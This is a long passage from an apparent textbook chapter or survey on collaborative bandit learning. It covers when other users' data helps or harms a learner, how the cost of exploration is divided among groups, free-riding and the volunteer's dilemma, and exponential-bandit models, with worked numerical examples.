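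Better click-through or forecasts may not raise users' payoffs much. Allcott and colleagues paid some Google users to switch to Bing for two weeks and, for part of this group, reversed the order of Bing's ordinary results. Users noticed and rated the results as less relevant, but their estimated loss was equivalent to about two cents over the two weeks and was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The estimate is imprecise, but it suggests that a 1.3-point rise in click-through would be worth little to the average user. This is one reason Allcott and colleagues expect that ordering Google to share its data would have only small effects.

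## Can other users' data leave someone worse off?

Extra observations can be useless, as the last section showed, and can also lower a user's payoff. Among identical users, this happens only if the learning rule uses new information poorly. It happens more easily when users have different preferences, because the data then reflect other users' tastes as well as the arms.

### Identical users

R(n) is short for R_A(n), the payoff from the first section that each user can expect when n users feed data to one learning rule. Jagadeesan and colleagues call a rule strictly information monotonic if R(n) rises with every user who joins. The last section showed that Thompson sampling has this property in the two-round example.

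A rule is information constant if R(n) is the same for every n. One such rule chooses between the two arms by coin toss in each round and ignores all results. Each round is then worth 0.55, so R(n) is 1.10 for every n. Greedy choice is also constant here, at 1.2, because every user chooses the safe arm and nobody learns anything.

Users may also see results from people who follow a different rule. A rule is side information monotonic if a user who follows it never expects less than R(1), whatever the others do. Greedy choice meets this condition in the example, because the greedy user's total rises from 1.2 to 1.4 if anyone else tries the risky arm in round one and stays at 1.2 otherwise.

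The theory of competing platforms relies on these properties, but some rules have none of them. One example uses the noisy risky arm from the last section, which succeeds 80% of the time if it is good and 20% if it is bad. The safe arm gives 0.55, the belief that the risky arm is good starts at 0.2, and there are two rounds. The rule is to try the risky arm whenever the belief is at least 0.2, so everyone tries it in round one.

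| Results of round one | Probability | New belief | Choice in round two | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One user: success | 32% | 0.5 | Risky | 0.50 |
| One user: failure | 68% | 0.06 | Safe | 0.55 |
| Two users: two successes | 16% | 0.8 | Risky | 0.68 |
| Two users: one of each | 32% | 0.2 | Risky | 0.32 |
| Two users: two failures | 52% | 0.02 | Safe | 0.55 |

In round two, a lone user's expected reward is 0.534, while each of two users who share results expects 0.497. The expected reward in round one is 0.32 in both cases, so sharing lowers the total from 0.854 to 0.817.

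A cut-off of 0.2 would make sense for someone with many rounds ahead, but in the last round it loses 0.23 for no benefit. A lone user never incurs this loss in round two, because a single result always moves the belief away from 0.2, but two users' results often cancel out and return it to 0.2.

For a single choice, the effect of other users' data depends on how the rule's expected payoff varies with the user's belief. The data may raise or lower the belief but leaves it unchanged on average. If the graph of payoff against belief curves or bends upwards, as it does for greedy choice and Thompson sampling, the expected gain from good news is therefore at least as large as the expected loss from bad news. Under the cut-off rule, the expected payoff drops from 0.55 to 0.32 at the cut-off, so data that moves the belief across that point can leave the user worse off.

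Over several rounds, other users' results also change what a user tries next, and so what they learn later. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that Thompson sampling is both strictly information monotonic and side information monotonic when two users share one risky and one safe arm. The result holds for any starting belief, any finite number of rounds and any discount factor, and also for a version that sometimes explores regardless of the belief.

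The results are much stronger without discounting. In a continuous-time model with a small, steady flow of outside information, essentially every rule has both properties, as long as it picks the right arm when the belief is at or very near 0 or 1. Intuitively, a user loses payoff only while uncertain, and although a rule may handle some beliefs badly, more data moves users through those beliefs faster. The cut-off rule above would meet this condition.

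The argument fails under discounting because earlier losses weigh more. The rule in the two-round example fails for a user who cares about nothing after round two, and it also fails for a user with a small enough discount factor. For a user who cares only about the current round, every rule is information constant, because the first choice comes before any data arrive.

Work on users who each care only about the round in which they arrive uses a different condition, Bayes monotonicity, which requires that a rule's expected payoff never fall from one round to the next. Jagadeesan and colleagues point out that a rule can meet this condition without being strictly or side information monotonic. For example, the cut-off rule's payoff rises from 0.32 to 0.534 with one user's data and from 0.32 to 0.497 with two users' data. The rule is Bayes monotone over these two rounds in either case, yet each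 user does better alone. This can happen because Bayes monotonicity compares payoffs between rounds, not between group sizes as R(n) does.

### When users want different things

Suppose m users each have n observations of the same arm. Each observation has noise with variance s², and the arm's true value differs between users with variance t². A user can estimate the arm's value to them from their own average or from the average of everyone's observations.

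The user's own average has a mean squared error of s²/n. The pooled average has much less noise, s²/(mn), but it estimates what the arm is worth to the group. The gap between the user's true value and the group's average has variance t²(1 − 1/m). The pooled average is therefore more accurate when

t²(1 − 1/m) + s²/(mn) < s²/n.

Moving the noise term to the right-hand side gives t²(1 − 1/m) < (s²/n)(1 − 1/m). The factor 1 − 1/m cancels, leaving n < s²/t². The pooled average therefore beats the user's own only while each user has fewer than s²/t² observations, regardless of how many users are in the pool. If s = 1 and t = 0.1, the crossover is at 100 observations per user.

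Partial pooling, or shrinkage, moves the user's own average part of the way towards the group's. In a large group, the best weight on the user's own average is n/(n + s²/t²). With s = 1 and t = 0.1, this weight is 20% after 25 observations, 50% after 100 and 80% after 400. The next table gives each method's typical error (root mean squared error), assuming that users' true values follow a bell curve.

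| Observations per user | Own average | Pooled average | Partial pooling | Users whom partial pooling hurts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 1% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 8% |
| 400 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.045 | 13% |

Partial pooling has the smallest error on average at every sample size, but not for every user. After 100 observations, it halves the noise in the user's own average but moves the estimate halfway to the group's value. If the arm is worth δ more or less to this user than to the average user, the mean squared error is 0.0025 + δ²/4, compared with 0.01 for the user's own average. Users with δ above about 0.17 are worse off. For a user with δ = 0.3, three standard deviations from the average, partial pooling raises the typical error from 0.10 to 0.16.

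With more data, partial pooling leaves more users worse off, but by less. After 400 observations, the user with δ = 0.3 has an error of 0.07 with pooling and 0.05 without it. Such a user has trouble telling early on that they are unusual, because the only evidence is their own noisy average.

A wrong estimate lowers a user's payoff only if it changes their choice. Two diners who rank the restaurants identically can safely pool their ratings even if one of them scores everything higher. *Black-Box Test-Time Personalization* (2026) uses this idea to group users, comparing them by which item each would like best in a random draw of candidates. If two users' favourites have similar distributions, the system can pool their data, even when they score individual items differently.

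Pooling also does not help with errors that all sources share. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) studies learning from several sources of feedback, each of which can deviate from the truth. Pooling M sources divides the noise variance by M, but if all the sources deviate in the same way, the bias stays as large as with one source.

### How long should users share?

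The crossover at s²/t² concerns estimates of one arm. In *On the optimal regret of collaborative personalized linear bandits*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) study users who must also choose between options as they learn. Every option has d features, such as a restaurant's decor and noise level, and a user's average payoff is a weighted sum of them. Users' weights follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ around an unknown average. Payoff noise has variance 1, and m users play for n rounds each.

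Huang and colleagues find three regimes, which depend on the number of rounds. The table leaves out constants and logarithms.

| Rounds per user, n | Total regret | Regret per user | Reduction compared with learning alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far fewer than d/(mσ²) | d√(mn) | d√(n/m) | By a factor of √m |
| About d/(m^(2γ)σ²), for γ between 0 and 1/2 | d·m^(1−γ)·√n | d√n/m^γ | By a factor of m^γ |
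| Far more than d/σ² | dm√n | d√n | None |

With few rounds, the users do as well as if they all had identical tastes. With more rounds, the advantage shrinks smoothly until each user does no better than they would alone. For example, with 25 users, four features and σ = 0.01, pooling cuts regret about fivefold for horizons up to roughly 1,600 rounds, by a factor of about 2.2 at 8,000 rounds, and not at all beyond about 40,000 rounds. The 40,000 is the crossover s²/t² again, here 10,000, multiplied by the four weights that each user has to learn.

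No algorithm can improve on these rates in the worst case, and Huang and colleagues give one that reaches them. The users start by acting as one learner that eliminates options in phases, with a smaller target error for its estimates in each phase. While the target error is larger than the differences between users, an estimate of the average user's weights is good enough for everybody. Once it is smaller, the users stop sharing data and each continues eliminating options with only their own.

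The same rates hold for each user's regret and for the total, so sharing never makes regret grow at a faster rate than learning alone, provided the users stop sharing in time. To know when to stop, they must know how much they differ, and the analysis assumes they do. The shared stage also drops options based on the average user's weights, so a user with very unusual weights could lose their best option.

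### Not knowing who is similar

Users may be of different types without knowing who belongs to which type. Chawla and colleagues give the example of a review that praises a pizzeria without saying whether the reviewer ate deep-dish or Neapolitan pizza. In their algorithm, users share only the name of the arm they have been playing most, and the recipient tests that arm against a short list of others. Bad recommendations therefore waste some tries but do not corrupt anyone's estimates.

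Their regret bound, given earlier, replaces a lone user's factor of K arms with MK/m + M, for M types and m users. The added M arises because the favourite arms of all M types keep circulating among users. With 100 users, 50 arms and five types, the factor in front of log T/Δ falls from 50 to 7.5. With ten arms and ten types, it rises from 10 to 11, so the bound shows no gain from pooling. If each user can identify four others of the same type, the added M shrinks to M/5, and the factor in this second case falls to 3.

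A badly designed pool can do worse than no pool. In *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026) simulate a tutoring chatbot that can answer in six teaching styles, such as rigorous proofs or guiding questions. Students arrive one after another and ask 24 questions each. For every question the system shows two answers, and the student, played by a language model, picks one. Each method is scored by the share of random choice's avoidable regret that it removes. Puech and colleagues test each method on three sets of 350 student visits.

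| Method | Eight student profiles | Students built from common traits | The same, with personal quirks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model for all students, ignoring the question | 17 | 32 | 34 |
| Start from the average student, then adapt | 23 | 37 | 38 |
| Learn each student from scratch | 30 | 27 | 28 |
| CODuel, the method that Puech and colleagues propose | 48 | 44 | 46 |

On the eight profiles, both simple ways of pooling do worse than learning about each student from scratch. They do better on the other two sets, probably because those students have more in common. The single pair of styles that had worked best for an earlier group of students scores only 5 on the eight profiles, compared with 17 and 22 on the other two sets. Puech and colleagues suggest that starting from the average student can pull the estimates towards a type that suits few actual students.

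CODuel is a form of partial pooling. It learns from past students which patterns of preference occur and how widely students vary around them, and it keeps some probability for students unlike any seen before. A version that ignored this variation, assuming a single type with no spread, had 9% to 30% more avoidable regret on the three sets.

CODuel also has what Puech and colleagues call an evidence gate, which lets it use shared data only while doing so has predicted past students' choices better than treating each student separately. In a simulated population whose members had nothing in common, sharing without the gate raised avoidable regret by 13% compared with learning each user alone. With the gate, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. But the gate depends on the average over past students, so it can stay open while sharing hurts a particular one. Puech and colleagues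 report that gains varied between profiles, and they offer no guarantee against harm. They tested the system only on simulated students, although two of them checked the simulated choices against their own judgment on 204 comparisons.

### A majority can harm a minority

More data can hurt even when one policy is best for everybody. Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues (2018), in *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation*, give an example in which a navigation system directs drivers to one of two bridges. Most drivers (95%) can reach only the top bridge. Of the remaining 5%, most can reach only the bottom bridge, but one in twenty can use either. The system has a choice to make only for this last group, which is 0.25% of all drivers. Over T drivers, the better bridge has an average payoff of 1/2, and the other's is lower by 1/√T.

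The system uses LinUCB, a version of UCB for options with features. Here it adds a larger bonus to the bridge with fewer observations. If it serves everyone, it soon has a lot of data on the top bridge, so the bottom bridge gets the larger bonus and the system sends the flexible drivers there. If it serves only the minority, it has more data on the bottom bridge and sends the flexible drivers over the top one.

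When the top bridge is better, the minority's regret stays below a constant if the system serves only them, but grows in proportion to √T if it also serves the majority. Raghavan and colleagues call this effect of one group on another a group externality. When the bottom bridge is better, the result is reversed and the majority's presence helps the minority. The system's bonus favors the same bridge in both cases, which is the better bridge in only one of them.

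No algorithm can avoid this completely. Detecting a difference of 1/√T between the bridges takes on the order of T observations, which is all the system will ever get. So if the two bridges are equally likely to be the better one, every algorithm has an expected regret of order √T, even one that ignores the majority's data. An algorithm that always matched the better of LinUCB's results with and without the majority would need constant regret whichever bridge was better, which is impossible.

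The harm in this example is small, though. With a million drivers, the bridges differ by 0.001 and about 2,500 drivers have a choice. Sending all of them the wrong way loses 2.5 units in total, when each trip is worth about 0.5. Baek and Farias (2021), in *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining*, call the example "somewhat pathological" because the gap between the bridges shrinks as the number of drivers grows. They show that the negative externalities disappear if the gap is fixed and the horizon keeps growing. The example still shows that more data can hurt, but it is weak evidence that majorities do serious harm over long periods.

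Diverse data can remove the problem. When features are fixed, trips over the top bridge provide no information about the bottom one, however many there are. Raghavan and colleagues consider options whose features vary slightly at random from one user to the next, as if each trip over one bridge also included some of the road that leads to the other. Ordinary trips then provide information about both bridges, so the system can choose greedily and still learn.

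The proof shows how a greedy algorithm can collect as much information as one that explores. If an option's features lie halfway between those of two others, the average of their payoffs, plus the right amount of extra noise, has the same distribution as a payoff from the option itself. A large enough batch of varied trips can therefore simulate any trip another algorithm would have chosen. The greedy algorithm learns at least as much from each batch as the other algorithm learns from one trip, and uses that information to make the choice that looks best.

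As a result, the minority's regret is at most a moderate multiple of the lowest regret that any algorithm could give it, with or without the majority, plus a term that grows only with powers of log T. The guarantee gets weaker as the features vary less, because both the multiple and the added term scale with 1/ρ², where ρ is the standard deviation of the variation. At ρ = 0.1, they include a factor of 100. The bounds average over a prior for the unknown weights, so they are not guaranteed to hold for every set of weights.

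Greedy choice also doesn't make current users explore for the benefit of later ones, and the random variation in the features helps keep the algorithm from getting stuck on a bad arm.

### Dividing the cost of exploring

Even if pooling leaves nobody worse off, one group may get none of the benefit. Baek and Farias give an example with three arms and two equally large groups. Group A can use arms 1 and 2, and group B can use arms 1 and 3. The average payoffs of the three arms are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and only the payoff of arm 1 is unknown. Both groups need to find out that arm 1 is worse than their alternative. Each try of arm 1 loses a member of A 0.2 on average and a member of B 0.4, so the total loss is smallest if A does all the testing, in which case only B benefits from pooling.

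With payoff noise of variance 1, ruling out an arm that trails by Δ takes about 2 log T/Δ² tries. Group A would need 50 log T tries on its own, for a regret of 10 log T. Group B would need only 12.5 log T tries, for a regret of 5 log T, because the arm trails its alternative by more. If they pool their data, 50 log T tries in total are enough for both groups. The lowest possible total regret is therefore 10 log T, with A making all the tries. A is then as well off as it would be alone, and B has no regret from exploration.

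Baek and Farias prove that this pattern is general when each group has a fixed set of arms. In the long run, any policy that minimizes total regret gives no benefit over learning alone to the group whose best arm has the lowest mean reward. UCB does this without any rule that favours one group. Arm 1's estimate plus its bonus rises slowly until it passes 0.5, when a member of A tries the arm and the bonus shrinks. This sum almost never reaches 0.7, so members of B rarely try arm 1.

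To find a fairer division, Baek and Farias use John Nash's bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the groups' gains over what each would get by learning alone. Nash showed in 1950 that this is the only solution that wastes nothing, treats identical parties identically, does not depend on the units in which each party's gains are measured, and does not change when options that nobody would have chosen are removed. If any group gains nothing, the product is zero, which rules out the division above.

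If B makes a fraction x of the tries, then A gains 10x log T and B gains (5 − 20x) log T. The product of their gains is largest at x = 1/8.

| Regret, in units of log T | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each group learns alone | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Lowest total regret | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Nash solution | 8.75 | 2.5 | 11.25 |

The Nash solution keeps three quarters of the total saving in this example. With G groups, Baek and Farias prove only that it keeps at least a share of order 1/√G in the worst case, which could be small when there are many groups. They also give an algorithm, PF-UCB, that reaches the Nash solution in the long run. When a user arrives, the algorithm checks whether their group has done less than its fair share of trying an arm that needs exploring. If so, the user gets that arm. Otherwise they get the arm that looks best.

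Baek and Farias also tested the approach on patient data for warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose can vary tenfold between patients. They treated race and age groups as the parties to the bargain. The Nash solution spread the benefits of pooling more evenly than a policy that minimized total regret, and its total regret was only slightly higher.

Sometimes the groups have no exploration they can divide. If arm 1 were best for A and poor for B, members of A would choose it anyway, and B would learn about it without trying it. Group A could gain nothing in return, because B has no access to the arm that A needs to learn about. Dividing exploration also assumes that a central planner picks everyone's arms. If members of B chose for themselves and could see A's results, they would have no reason to make their one try in eight.

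## Why would a user wait for others to explore?

A planner can tell each user when to explore, but users who choose for themselves weigh the loss from exploring against the chance that someone else will do it. The two-round example is small enough for us to work out exactly what they do.

### The two-round example as a game

Each of n users picks an arm in round one without knowing what the others will pick. Everyone then sees all the results and picks again. A user who tries the risky arm in round one expects a total reward of 1.3, whatever the others do. A user who picks the safe arm in round one expects 1.4 if at least one other user tries the risky arm and 1.2 if nobody does.

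The best choice therefore depends only on P, the probability that at least one of the others explores. Waiting gives 1.2 + 0.2P, which is more than 1.3 exactly when P is above one half.

In one type of equilibrium, a single user explores and the rest wait. The explorer's payoff would drop from 1.3 to 1.2 if they waited, and a waiting user's would drop from 1.4 to 1.3 if they explored, so no user gains by switching. Pooling leaves the explorer with the solo optimum and gives everyone else 0.1 more, and the average payoff is the cooperative optimum of 1.4 − 0.1/n. But there are n such equilibria, one for each possible explorer, and every user prefers those in which someone else explores.

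If the users are alike and cannot agree on an explorer, the natural prediction is the symmetric equilibrium, in which each explores with the same probability q. People randomize only between options that are equally good, so P must be exactly one half. The probability that none of the other n − 1 users explores is then also one half:

(1 − q)^(n−1) = 1/2, which gives q = 1 − 2^(−1/(n−1)).

The probability that nobody at all explores is (1 − q)^n, or 2^(−n/(n−1)).

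| Users | Chance that each explores | Chance that nobody does | Payoff per user | Cooperative optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 1.3 | 1.35 |
| 3 | 29% | 35% | 1.3 | 1.367 |
| 10 | 7% | 46% | 1.3 | 1.39 |
| 100 | 0.7% | 49.7% | 1.3 | 1.399 |

In the symmetric equilibrium, waiting cancels the whole gain from pooling at every group size. Users who randomize must expect the same payoff from waiting as from exploring, which is worth 1.3, so everyone gets only the solo optimum. No equilibrium can give anyone less because, as Hörner and Skrzypacz point out, a user can always ignore the others and do what they would do alone.

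With two users, both explore a quarter of the time, which wastes one try and loses the pair 0.1. Another quarter of the time neither explores, which loses them 0.3. Three quarters of the expected loss therefore comes from nobody exploring, and that share grows with the size of the group.

There are also equilibria in between, in which some users always wait and the others randomize as if they were the whole group. If two of three users each toss a coin to decide whether to explore and the third always waits, the third expects a payoff of 1.35 and the other two expect 1.3 each. There are 2^n − 1 equilibria, one for each nonempty set of users who might explore.

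Users who follow a fixed rule can do better than users who each do what is best for themselves. Three users who follow Thompson sampling average about 1.319, but any one of them could get 1.35 by waiting for the others to explore, so users who choose freely would not all keep following the rule.

The cancellation is exact because one try reveals everything, so an explorer gains nothing from other people's tries. With noisy payoffs, explorers also learn from each other, and some of the gain from pooling can remain. In longer problems, users who wait can still explore later, as continuous-time models allow. Rogers' paradox, a similar result in anthropology, is that the ability to copy others leaves a population no better off on average.

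### The volunteer's dilemma

The game above is a volunteer's dilemma, which the sociologist Andreas Diekmann described in 1985. Everyone in a group gains b if at least one member gives up c. Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017), in *Let Me, or Let George?*, give the example of commuters who pass a broken traffic signal, each wondering whether someone else has already reported it.

In the two-round example, b is 0.2 and c is 0.1. In the symmetric equilibrium, the chance that nobody explores rises towards c/b as the group grows, so groups are most likely to neglect exploration that is barely worthwhile for one person. If round two counts 0.6 times as much as round one, b falls to 0.12. A lone user should still explore, but two users both wait 69% of the time, and in a very large group nobody explores about 83% of the time.

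Laboratory evidence supports only half of this prediction. In *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017) varied group size and found that each person volunteered less often in larger groups, as the theory predicts. But the chance that nobody volunteered fell with group size, whereas the theory predicts a rise. They explain this with a model that adds random variation to people's choices. In the two-round game with 100 users, the equilibrium has each user exploring 0.7% of the time. If each explored 3% of the time instead, by mistake or out of curiosity, the chance that nobody did would fall from about 50% to 5%.

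Some people also want to be the one who volunteers. Bergstrom and colleagues put subjects in groups of two to eight and gave all but one member of each group a $10 bonus. Anyone with a bonus could offer to give up $1 (or $4 in other sessions) so that the member without one would get nearly as much, and only the first volunteer paid. Depending on the version, 15% to 36% of subjects volunteered at the first possible instant, as if they preferred to be the donor. They conclude that there are enough such people to overcome free-riding unless the task needs widespread participation.

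That exception matters for bandit problems because a noisy arm may take dozens of tries to assess. People also give money to an unlucky stranger for different reasons than they try an uncertain option, so the percentages may not apply to exploration.

### How much does a free rider save in a long problem?

In the two-round example, a free rider avoids a single loss of 0.1. With noisy payoffs and many rounds, a lone user's regret grows at least with log t. Jung and colleagues prove that a free rider can do better by watching a learner who relies only on their own observations. If the free rider sees the learner's choices and payoffs, and the same arm is best for both, the free rider can keep regret below a constant, however long the problem lasts.

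The free rider divides time into epochs, each twice as long as the last, with epoch j starting at round 2^j. In each epoch they do the following:

1. Count how often the learner has tried each arm, and compare the count with a quota of γj tries, where γ is a fixed number.
2. If the learner has tried an arm too few times, try it until the combined total meets the quota.
3. Average the observations of each arm, and play the arm with the highest average for the rest of the epoch.

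This works because the chance of picking a wrong arm shrinks faster than the epochs grow. Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the best arm leads by Δ, and γ is 4 ln 2/Δ². The bound on the chance of a wrong pick then falls fourfold each epoch, while the epoch only doubles in length. The bound on the expected loss from wrong picks therefore halves each epoch, so the total stays finite. If the lead is 0.5, the quota rises by about 11 tries per arm each epoch and reaches 144 at round 8,192.

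The quota grows with log t, and so does the learner's own exploration. A learner who almost stopped trying an arm would behave nearly the same way if that arm were actually the best, and their regret would then be very large. A learner who wants low regret in every case therefore has to keep trying every arm, and a free rider can use the results.

The learner also has to meet the quota reliably. Jung and colleagues originally required only that the learner make enough tries on average, but they later found a counterexample, and the corrected theorem requires enough tries with high probability. The average can be high enough even if the learner sometimes barely explores, and in those cases the free rider has to explore instead.

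A user who waits also needs the others to explore enough. Jung and colleagues prove that a UCB learner with k arms eventually tries each arm at least about α ln t/(8k²) times, where α sets the size of the uncertainty bonus. With ten arms and a lead of 0.5, that minimum meets the quota only if α is in the thousands, while their simulation uses 2. UCB usually explores much more than the proven minimum, but the guarantee for ordinary settings comes from a simpler strategy.

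### Copying without seeing payoffs

The simpler strategy is to play whichever arm the learner has tried most often so far, which the free rider can do without seeing any rewards. This fails in round t only if the best arm has had at most half of the learner's tries, and by then the learner has lost about Δt/2. If the chance of such a large loss falls fast enough as t grows, the free rider's expected number of mistakes stays below a constant. UCB meets this condition for any α above 1/2.

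Jung and colleagues simulated a UCB learner and a copier on ten arms with success rates of 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%. Averaged over 100 runs, the copier's regret stopped growing after a limited number of rounds. By the usual approximation, a UCB learner with their settings has a regret of about 28 ln t after t rounds on these arms, which is about 260 after 10,000 rounds and 390 after a million.

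The copier's constant can still be large. The copier loses payoff while the learner is still identifying the better arm, which takes at least on the order of 1/Δ² tries, so the constant is at least of order 1/Δ. When the arms are close together and the horizon is short, free-riding saves little.

A learner's low average regret does not make copying safe. Jung and colleagues describe a learner who works in blocks, each three times as long as the last. In block j, with probability 1/3^j, the learner gives up and plays the worst-looking arm throughout. Long bad blocks are rare enough that the learner's average regret grows only with log t. But the copier follows the learner into every bad block, so the copier's regret is not constant. Jung and colleagues say it grows in proportion to t, but their calculation omits the 1/3^j chance of giving up. With that included, the copier loses a roughly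 constant amount per block on average, so their regret also grows with log t. A free rider who sees payoffs and uses the quota method does not have this problem.

A free rider also needs to know whom to copy. *Exploiting Expertise of Non-Expert and Diverse Agents in Social Bandit Learning* (2026) studies a learner who sees only other people's choices, which may be irrelevant to the learner's problem or even misleading. Jung and colleagues leave open whether a free rider who sees only choices can keep regret constant without knowing which of the others are good learners.

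A learner's choices reveal much less about how good each arm is than about which one is best. Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, cite a lower bound on an observer's error in estimating an arm's average payoff from choices alone. The error shrinks no faster than one over the square root of the number of times the learner tried the arm. Good learners try bad arms only about log T times in T rounds, so going from a thousand rounds to a million reduces the bound for a bad arm by a factor of only about 1.4.

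Petriconi and colleagues show that an observer can recover a learner's estimates of the differences between the arms' average rewards if the learner randomizes in a way similar to Thompson sampling. Such a learner's chance of picking an arm depends on the arm's estimated average and the uncertainty about it. Given the prior and the noise level, the observer can work out the uncertainty from how many times each arm was tried, then solve for the differences between the estimated averages. This works while the learner is still exploring. Once the learner plays one arm nearly all the time, very different estimates of the other arms would produce almost the same choices.

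### When users' tastes differ

Copying the most popular arm can fail badly if the free rider's tastes differ from other users'. In Jung and colleagues' model of diners, a free rider can still keep regret constant if their weights on a restaurant's features are a combination of other users' weights. For example, a diner whose tastes are exactly halfway between Ann's and Ben's can estimate their own payoff from each restaurant by averaging Ann's and Ben's mean payoffs there.

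The others must have tried each restaurant often enough, and the required number of visits rises with the sum of the squared coefficients in the combination, because larger coefficients magnify the noise in the others' experience. That sum is 0.5 for the diner halfway between Ann and Ben, and 13 for someone whose tastes equal three times Ann's minus twice Ben's. With the same lead, the second diner therefore needs 26 times as many observations from each of Ann and Ben.

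The free rider also needs to know both the others' tastes and their payoffs. Without the tastes, low ratings for a curry house could mean that the curry is too mild or too hot. Jung and colleagues use a similar example to prove that a free rider who doesn't know the others' tastes may have regret of order log T, the same order as a user who learns alone.

A free rider who sees others' choices but not their payoffs may also need to explore, even if the free rider knows everyone's tastes. Suppose one diner cares only about food and another only about decor, and each settles on the restaurant that is best in that respect. A third diner, who cares about both, might prefer a restaurant that is good in both respects but best in neither. The other two try it a few times and then stop, whether or not the third diner would like it, so the third diner can't learn this from their choices and has to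 try it.

### What makes waiting worthwhile?

Jung and colleagues measure the incentive to free-ride, but their learner explores regardless of what the free rider does. If two users each copied the other's most-tried arm, neither would learn anything. Barnea and colleagues describe an equilibrium in which one user does all the exploring. This is the long-run version of the single-explorer equilibrium above, and the explorer again gets only the reward it could get by playing optimally alone.

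Users have less reason to wait when their group already shares exploration evenly. A member who stops exploring avoids only their own share of the regret, which was about 2.5 in the earlier example with 100 users. A user learning alone had a regret of about 166, so each member would lose much more if the arrangement collapsed than they would gain by not exploring.

Users have a reason to wait only if exploring means giving up some reward now. In the two-round game, whether it does depends on the starting belief. The next table shows the results for ten users.

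| Belief that the risky arm is good | A lone user in round one | Ten users acting as one | Ten users choosing for themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.6 | Tries the risky arm | All try it | All try it |
| 3/7 to 0.6 | Tries the risky arm | One tries it | One tries it, or several randomize |
| 0.12 to 3/7 | Plays safe | One tries it | All play safe |
| Below 0.12 | Plays safe | All play safe | All play safe |

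Above a belief of 0.6, the risky arm already has the higher expected payoff, so users choose it without waiting for others. Between 0.12 and 3/7, the problem is worse than the volunteer's dilemma because nobody explores in any equilibrium. At a belief of 0.4, for example, an explorer expects 1.16, less than the 1.2 from playing safe. If ten users coordinated, one would explore and the group would average 1.34 per user. The group's cut-off belief falls as the group grows, while an individual user's stays at 3/7, so this range widens with each additional user.

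Waiting is also worthwhile only if the information arrives in time. Suppose the game has three rounds and the belief starts at 0.5 again. If everyone sees all payoffs, a user who waits while someone else explores gets 0.6 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 2.2, compared with 2.1 for exploring. If users see only each other's choices, a user who waits must see the explorer's choice in round two before copying it in round three. Waiting then yields 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.8 = 2.0, so everyone explores in round one. Each user gets 2.1, the same as a lone user, because all but one of the tries are redundant.

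*Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* finds the same tendency in a richer model. Users always explore more when payoffs are private than when everyone can see them. In equilibria without randomization, they explore at least as much as is best for the group, and sometimes more.

Finally, a user will wait only if they expect somebody else to explore. In the two-round game with a belief of 0.5, they have to think the probability of this is above 50%. Barnea and colleagues give examples where it could easily be that high, such as navigation apps that learn from everyone's trips, hospitals that share trial data, and AI agents that could reuse each other's findings on similar tasks. A driver who knows that thousands of others use the same app has little reason to test an uncertain road.

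## How much exploration remains when everyone can wait?

In the two-round game, users have only one chance to act on what others find. *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2004; published in *Econometrica* in 2005) provides the standard model of a longer problem, in which users who wait can still explore later. The model has exact solutions, so we can calculate how much exploration and how much of the gain from pooling remain.

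### A good arm that pays at random moments

Each of N users has a safe arm that pays s per unit of time and a risky arm that is either good for everyone or bad for everyone. A bad arm never pays. A good arm pays lump sums at random moments, on average λ times per unit of time, for an average total of g per unit of time, which is more than s. The wait for the first lump sum from a good arm follows an exponential distribution, which is why these problems are called "exponential bandits". Keller and colleagues' examples are health authorities testing a drug that is either highly effective or little better than a placebo, and oil companies deciding whether to drill at an unexplored site.

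Users see each other's choices and payoffs. A bad arm cannot succeed, so the first success proves that the arm is good, and everyone uses it from then on. Before the first success, users can divide their time between the two arms in any proportion.

The shared belief p that the arm is good falls while users explore without success. The probability of no success after a combined exploration time A is e^(−λA) if the arm is good and 1 if it is bad, so the odds that the arm is good are multiplied by e^(−λA), no matter who explored. If the combined rate of exploration is K (K = 3 if three users explore full time), p falls at the rate Kλp(1 − p).

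The example below uses s = 1, g = 2 and a starting belief of one half. One unit of time is the average wait for a success when one user explores a good arm full time, so λ = 1. Users discount future payoffs at rate r = 1, so the ratio μ = r/λ, which measures impatience relative to the speed of learning, is also 1. Payoffs are discounted averages per unit of time. A user who always chooses the safe arm therefore gets 1, and one who knew the other arm's type from the start would get 1.5 on average.

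### The loss and the benefit from exploring

At belief p, the risky arm pays gp on average, so exploring full time loses c(p) = s − gp per unit of time, or 1 − 2p in the example. A user who cares only about the present stops exploring when the belief falls to s/g, below which exploring loses money. In the example, this belief is one half.

Exploring also has a benefit. With u(p) for the user's expected payoff at belief p and u′(p) for its slope, the benefit per unit of exploration is

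b = λp[g − u(p) − (1 − p)u′(p)]/r.

A success arrives at rate λp and raises the user's expected payoff from u to g. When none arrives, the belief drifts down and the expected payoff usually falls with it. The last term accounts for this fall. Dividing by r makes a permanent improvement comparable with the current loss.

At the belief where a lone user gives up, the expected payoff is just s and the curve is flat, so the benefit is λp(g − s)/r. In the example this equals p. The loss equals the benefit when 1 − 2p = p, so the lone user stops at a belief of 1/3. If N users act as one, a success helps all of them, while the loss from each unit of exploration is the same as before. They should stop when 1 − 2p = Np, at a belief of 1/(N + 2). The general formula for the cooperative cut-off is

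μs/((μ + N)(g − s) + μs),

and setting N = 1 gives the solo cut-off. Only the ratio of μ to N matters, so a group of ten should persist exactly as long as a lone user who is ten times as patient.

### Amount and intensity

Keller and colleagues separate two things that can go wrong. The intensity of exploration is the combined rate K at a given moment. The amount is the total over time. If the belief starts at p₀ and users stop at p₁ without a success, the amount is

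[ln((1 − p₁)/p₁) − ln((1 − p₀)/p₀)]/λ,

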